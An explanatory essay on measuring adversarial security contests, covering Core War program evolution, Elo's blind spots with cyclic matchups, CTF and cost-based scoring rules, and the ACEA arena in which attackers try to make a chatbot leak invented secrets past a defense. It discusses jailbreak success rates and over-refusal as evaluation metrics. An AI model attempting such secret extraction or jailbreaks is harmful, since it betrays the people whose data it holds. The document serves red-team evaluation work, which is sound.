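*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of over-specialization in Core War, a game in which small programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. The researchers used a language model to evolve a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied 96.3% of the human-written ones, but a single evolved program beat or tied only 27.9% on average.

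The researchers then ran the process for several rounds, each time evolving a program to beat its predecessors. Training against up to ten predecessors instead of just the latest reduced the number of three-program cycles by 77%. Later programs also did better against human-written programs they had not trained against. Results against these outside opponents are much better evidence of general skill than results against a program's own predecessors, although the human-written programs represent only strategies that people had thought of.

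Testing a defender against a held-out attacker can show that it generalizes to that attacker, and testing it against several varied ones gives stronger evidence of generalization. These tests can't establish the defender's worst case, or exploitability, because a better attack may exist.

### What an Elo rating hides

Elo ratings, which chess made famous, reduce each player's record to one number. If player i has rating Rᵢ and player j has rating Rⱼ, the predicted probability that i wins is

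P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400))

so a player rated 241 points above its opponent should win 80% of the time. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, show that ratings settle when each player's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. In the circular table, every attacker and every defender wins half of its matches overall. All six therefore receive the same rating, and Elo predicts 50% for every pairing, when the real figures are 20%, 50% and 80%.

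Ratings based only on the training matches are worse. The side that had just trained won 80% of each match, so each new player gets a rating 241 points above the opponent it trained against. D3 ends up 963 points above D1, and Elo predicts that A1 would beat D3 about once in 1,000 attempts. The ratings would climb at the same rate in both runs, even though A1 succeeds 2% of the time in the improving run and 80% of the time in the circular run.

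This also happens with real programs. Balduzzi and colleagues examined two versions of AlphaGo and another Go program, Zen. The first version beat the second in 70% of games, the second beat Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first in 60%. Elo ratings gave the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) also notes cyclic behavior in the video games StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Age of Empires II.

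A player's Elo rating can also rise because someone adds copies of an opponent it beats. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) gives a case in which one agent wins most of its contests against each of two others but gets the same rating as one of them.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose two remedies. The first gives each player extra numbers that describe whom it tends to beat, and it picked the right favorite in all three pairings in the Go example. The second, Nash averaging, treats the table as a game and weights opponents by their probabilities in the game's equilibrium. In the circular run, the three kinds of attacker get equal weight however many copies of each there are. In the improving run, A3 gets all the weight because it does best against every defender, so the defenders' scores are 95%, 80% and 20%. Nash averaging solves the problem of duplicates, but it can't account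 for attackers missing from the table.

Elo is still reasonable for limited purposes. Pahwa and colleagues used it to help decide which code reviewers to replace during training and which one to test at the end, but they measured progress using fixed and held-out opponents.

### One match under two scoring rules

Defenders also have to keep their systems working, so a contest needs some way to combine security with availability. Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, survey several. MIT Lincoln Laboratory used an additive rule in one attack-defense CTF:

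defense = w₁ × flags kept + w₂ × flags unaltered + w₃ × checks passed

total = w × defense + (1 − w) × rivals' flags captured

where every quantity is a share between 0 and 1 and the organizers choose the weights. The 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge instead multiplied availability, security and evaluation.

Suppose two teams run one service for ten rounds, with a new flag each round. The active team's patch stops every attack, but the patched service passes only half of its checks. The team also captures its rival's flag in four rounds. The idle team leaves its service alone, so it passes every check but loses those four flags. With equal weights on the three parts of defense, and equal weights on attack and defense, the additive scores are:

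active: [(1 + 1 + 0.5)/3 + 0.4] / 2 = 0.617

idle: [(0.6 + 1 + 1)/3 + 0] / 2 = 0.433

Under the 2016 rule, ignoring the downtime for installing the patch, the average scores per round are:

active: 0.5 × 2 × 1.4 = 1.4

idle: 1 × 1.6 × 1 = 1.6

The active team wins under the additive rule and loses under the multiplicative one. Two variations make the difference clearer:

| Entry | Additive, out of 1 | Multiplicative, out of 4 |
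|---|---|---|
| Active team | 0.617 | 1.4 |
| Idle team | 0.433 | 1.6 |
| Active team with its own service switched off | 0.533 | 0 |
| Idle team when no attack works | 0.5 | 2 |

An additive rule lets a team offset poor availability with points from other parts of the score. With these weights, a team that switches off its service and keeps attacking beats one that runs its service perfectly but loses four flags. A multiplicative rule prevents this, but it penalizes downtime most for the teams that are otherwise doing best. Losing ten percentage points of availability lowers a team's score by 0.4 in a round where it is secure and attacking successfully, and by 0.1 when it is neither.

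An idle team that nobody can attack earns half the maximum under both rules, so multiplication is not the reason inactivity is rewarded. The DEF CON rule also multiplies by availability, but it starts from flags captured minus flags lost. It would give the active team (4 − 0) × 0.5 = 2 points, the idle team −4, and an idle team that nobody attacked 0. Iannacone and Bridges cite the 2016 do-nothing entry as a warning that a single security score can encourage bad security decisions.

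### Scoring security as a cost

Iannacone and Bridges propose measuring everything in dollars instead:

total cost = cost of breaches + cost of defense

The cost of defense includes equipment, staff time, checking alerts and cleaning up after attacks. The researchers adapted this model for a planned competition by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which programs would look for attacks on six isolated computing environments for an hour. An attack that lasts t minutes costs

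$14,800 × 2^(−25/t²)

or about $7 after a minute and a half, $2,160 after three minutes and $7,400 after five. Each alert costs $80 to check, each real attack costs another $400 to clean up, and each megabyte of data that the detector uses costs $150.

To test the rule, they simulated seven detectors, including one that did nothing. With 12 attacks, doing nothing cost $159,093 on average, while the cheapest detector cost $11,010. With no attacks, doing nothing was free, so it was the best option. This is a sensible way to treat a passive entry, because its score depends on the damage it allows.

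The prices are the main weakness. Iannacone and Bridges argue that similar tools will still be ranked correctly with wrong prices, as long as the same prices apply to every tool, but their simulation is a counterexample. The cheapest detector beat a faster one that cost $12,260, mainly because it used 6.2 megabytes of data and the faster one used 22. They priced data at $150 per megabyte, and the faster detector would have won if the price had been below about $71. They reached $150 by multiplying an ordinary price by 43,800, to make an hour of data comparable with roughly a year's worth of attacks.

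In another example, the researchers evaluate a network monitor they had built earlier. It checks 86,400 time periods a month, so its false-positive rate of 2.84% would produce 2,454 false alarms, costing about $196,000. They then suppose that tuning reduces the rate to 0.56% and conclude that the monitor would save money, but they count only 14 false alarms a month, when 0.56% of 86,400 is about 484. Those 484 alarms would cost nearly $39,000 a month, about three times the estimated cost of having no monitor.

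The simulations also assume each detector's speed and accuracy, and no attacker responds to the detectors. The results are good evidence that the rule penalizes idleness and indiscriminate alerts, but weak evidence that a clever competitor couldn't exploit it. The competition version has no penalty for downtime, and would need one to score a defender that patches or shuts down services.

### ACEA's head-to-head matches

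*ACEA* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, September 2026) introduced an arena in which one team's attacker faces another team's defense. Both connect to a shared target, a chatbot that holds invented secrets. The defense can block or rewrite an attack before it reaches the target, or filter the answer afterward. Because the secrets are known, the arena can distinguish a real leak from text that only looks confidential.

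When a defense blocks an attack, ACEA still runs the attack on the target but withholds the answer. This shows whether the defense stopped something dangerous or something the target would have refused anyway. ACEA also reports an attributed defense rate, which counts only rounds in which the defense blocked the attack or filtered the answer. In one 30-round run, a deliberately minimal defense had a defense rate of 100% but an attributed rate of 0%, because the defense blocked nothing and the target refused every attack by itself.

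Shen and colleagues tested one attacker against two kinds of defense, each running on a large and a small model, with up to four targets. The minimal defense on the small model had these results:

| Target | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.3% |
| Ministral 3B | 70.0% |

A defense's score therefore means little unless the tester names the target. The experiments are too small to support finer conclusions. The GPT-4o figure averages three runs, which gave 20%, 0% and 20%, and each of the others comes from a single run of 30 rounds. The researchers conclude that the kind of defense matters more than the model running it, but they compared only two kinds. They also didn't record which models served as targets, and worked this out afterward from server logs.

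Every round in the Adversarial Co-Evolution Arena (ACEA) is an attack, so a defense that blocked everything would get a perfect attributed rate. No model's weights change, despite the "Co-Evolution" in the name, so agents can adapt only by reading hints about earlier rounds. The arena could still be a convenient place to test a jointly trained defender against other people's attackers, provided the tester measures over-refusal separately.

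### Figures to report with a security score

Attack success rates should be reported together with over-refusal rates. In the jailbreak experiments by Pahwa and colleagues, attacks succeeded 36.0% of the time without a guard and 4.6% with the jointly trained one, while refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest rose only from 2.1% to 3.8%. Together, these results are much better evidence for the guard than the drop in successful attacks alone. XSTest can miss some over-refusal, however. AdvGame's Llama defender did well on it but refused many disguised harmless requests. For software, the equivalent measure is availability. Patches also need human review, as the AI Cyber Challenge showed.

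The attack budget can change which defender looks better. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing success rates under different conditions is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. A larger sample doesn't fix the mismatch. Suppose each attempt against defender X has a 4% chance of success whatever the attacker's goal, while defender Y always fails on 10% of goals and never on the rest. With one attempt per goal, attackers succeed 4% of the time against X and 10% against Y. With 25 attempts per goal, they succeed on about 64% of goals against X (1 − 0.96²⁵) and still 10% against Y. A report should therefore give the number of attempts, the computing power and what the attacker could see.

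Chouldechova and colleagues also separate the definition of a successful attack from the judge that applies it. A precise success rate can still be wrong if the judge makes systematic mistakes, so confidence intervals don't replace checking the judge.

Detectors should be scored at a realistic prevalence (the share of cases that are attacks or flaws). The code reviewer that Pahwa and colleagues trained did well on a balanced test, but most of its alarms would be false in ordinary use, where flaws are rare.

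Uncertainty is especially important when looking for patterns in a cross-play table. Pahwa and colleagues used 120 valid attacks for each pairing, which still left a margin of error of 4 to 9 percentage points. They also considered counting pairs of saved models in which neither did better against every opponent, since many such pairs might suggest a cycle. They rejected this count because noise alone would produce about 14 such pairs out of 15. If three players are equally good and luck decides each pairing, they still form a cycle a quarter of the time. More matches reduce this noise, but only repeated training runs show whether the training method gives consistent results.

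Draws and system failures need their own counts. A 200–200 draw on Hack The Box could mean that both defenses worked or that neither attacker found anything. ACEA once had a similar problem when the scores from a 30-round match added up to only 27. Its developers added a "partial" grade for rounds where the attacker missed its goal but the target leaked something else. ACEA still assigns default scores when it can't read the judge's output, so it counts a software failure as a result.

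Suppose an attacker succeeds in 10 of 100 rounds, fails in 60 and crashes in 30. Its success rate is 10% across all rounds but 14% across the rounds it completed. Both figures are correct, but a reader needs the number of crashes to interpret them. If the defender had crashed instead, those 30 rounds would count as lost availability.
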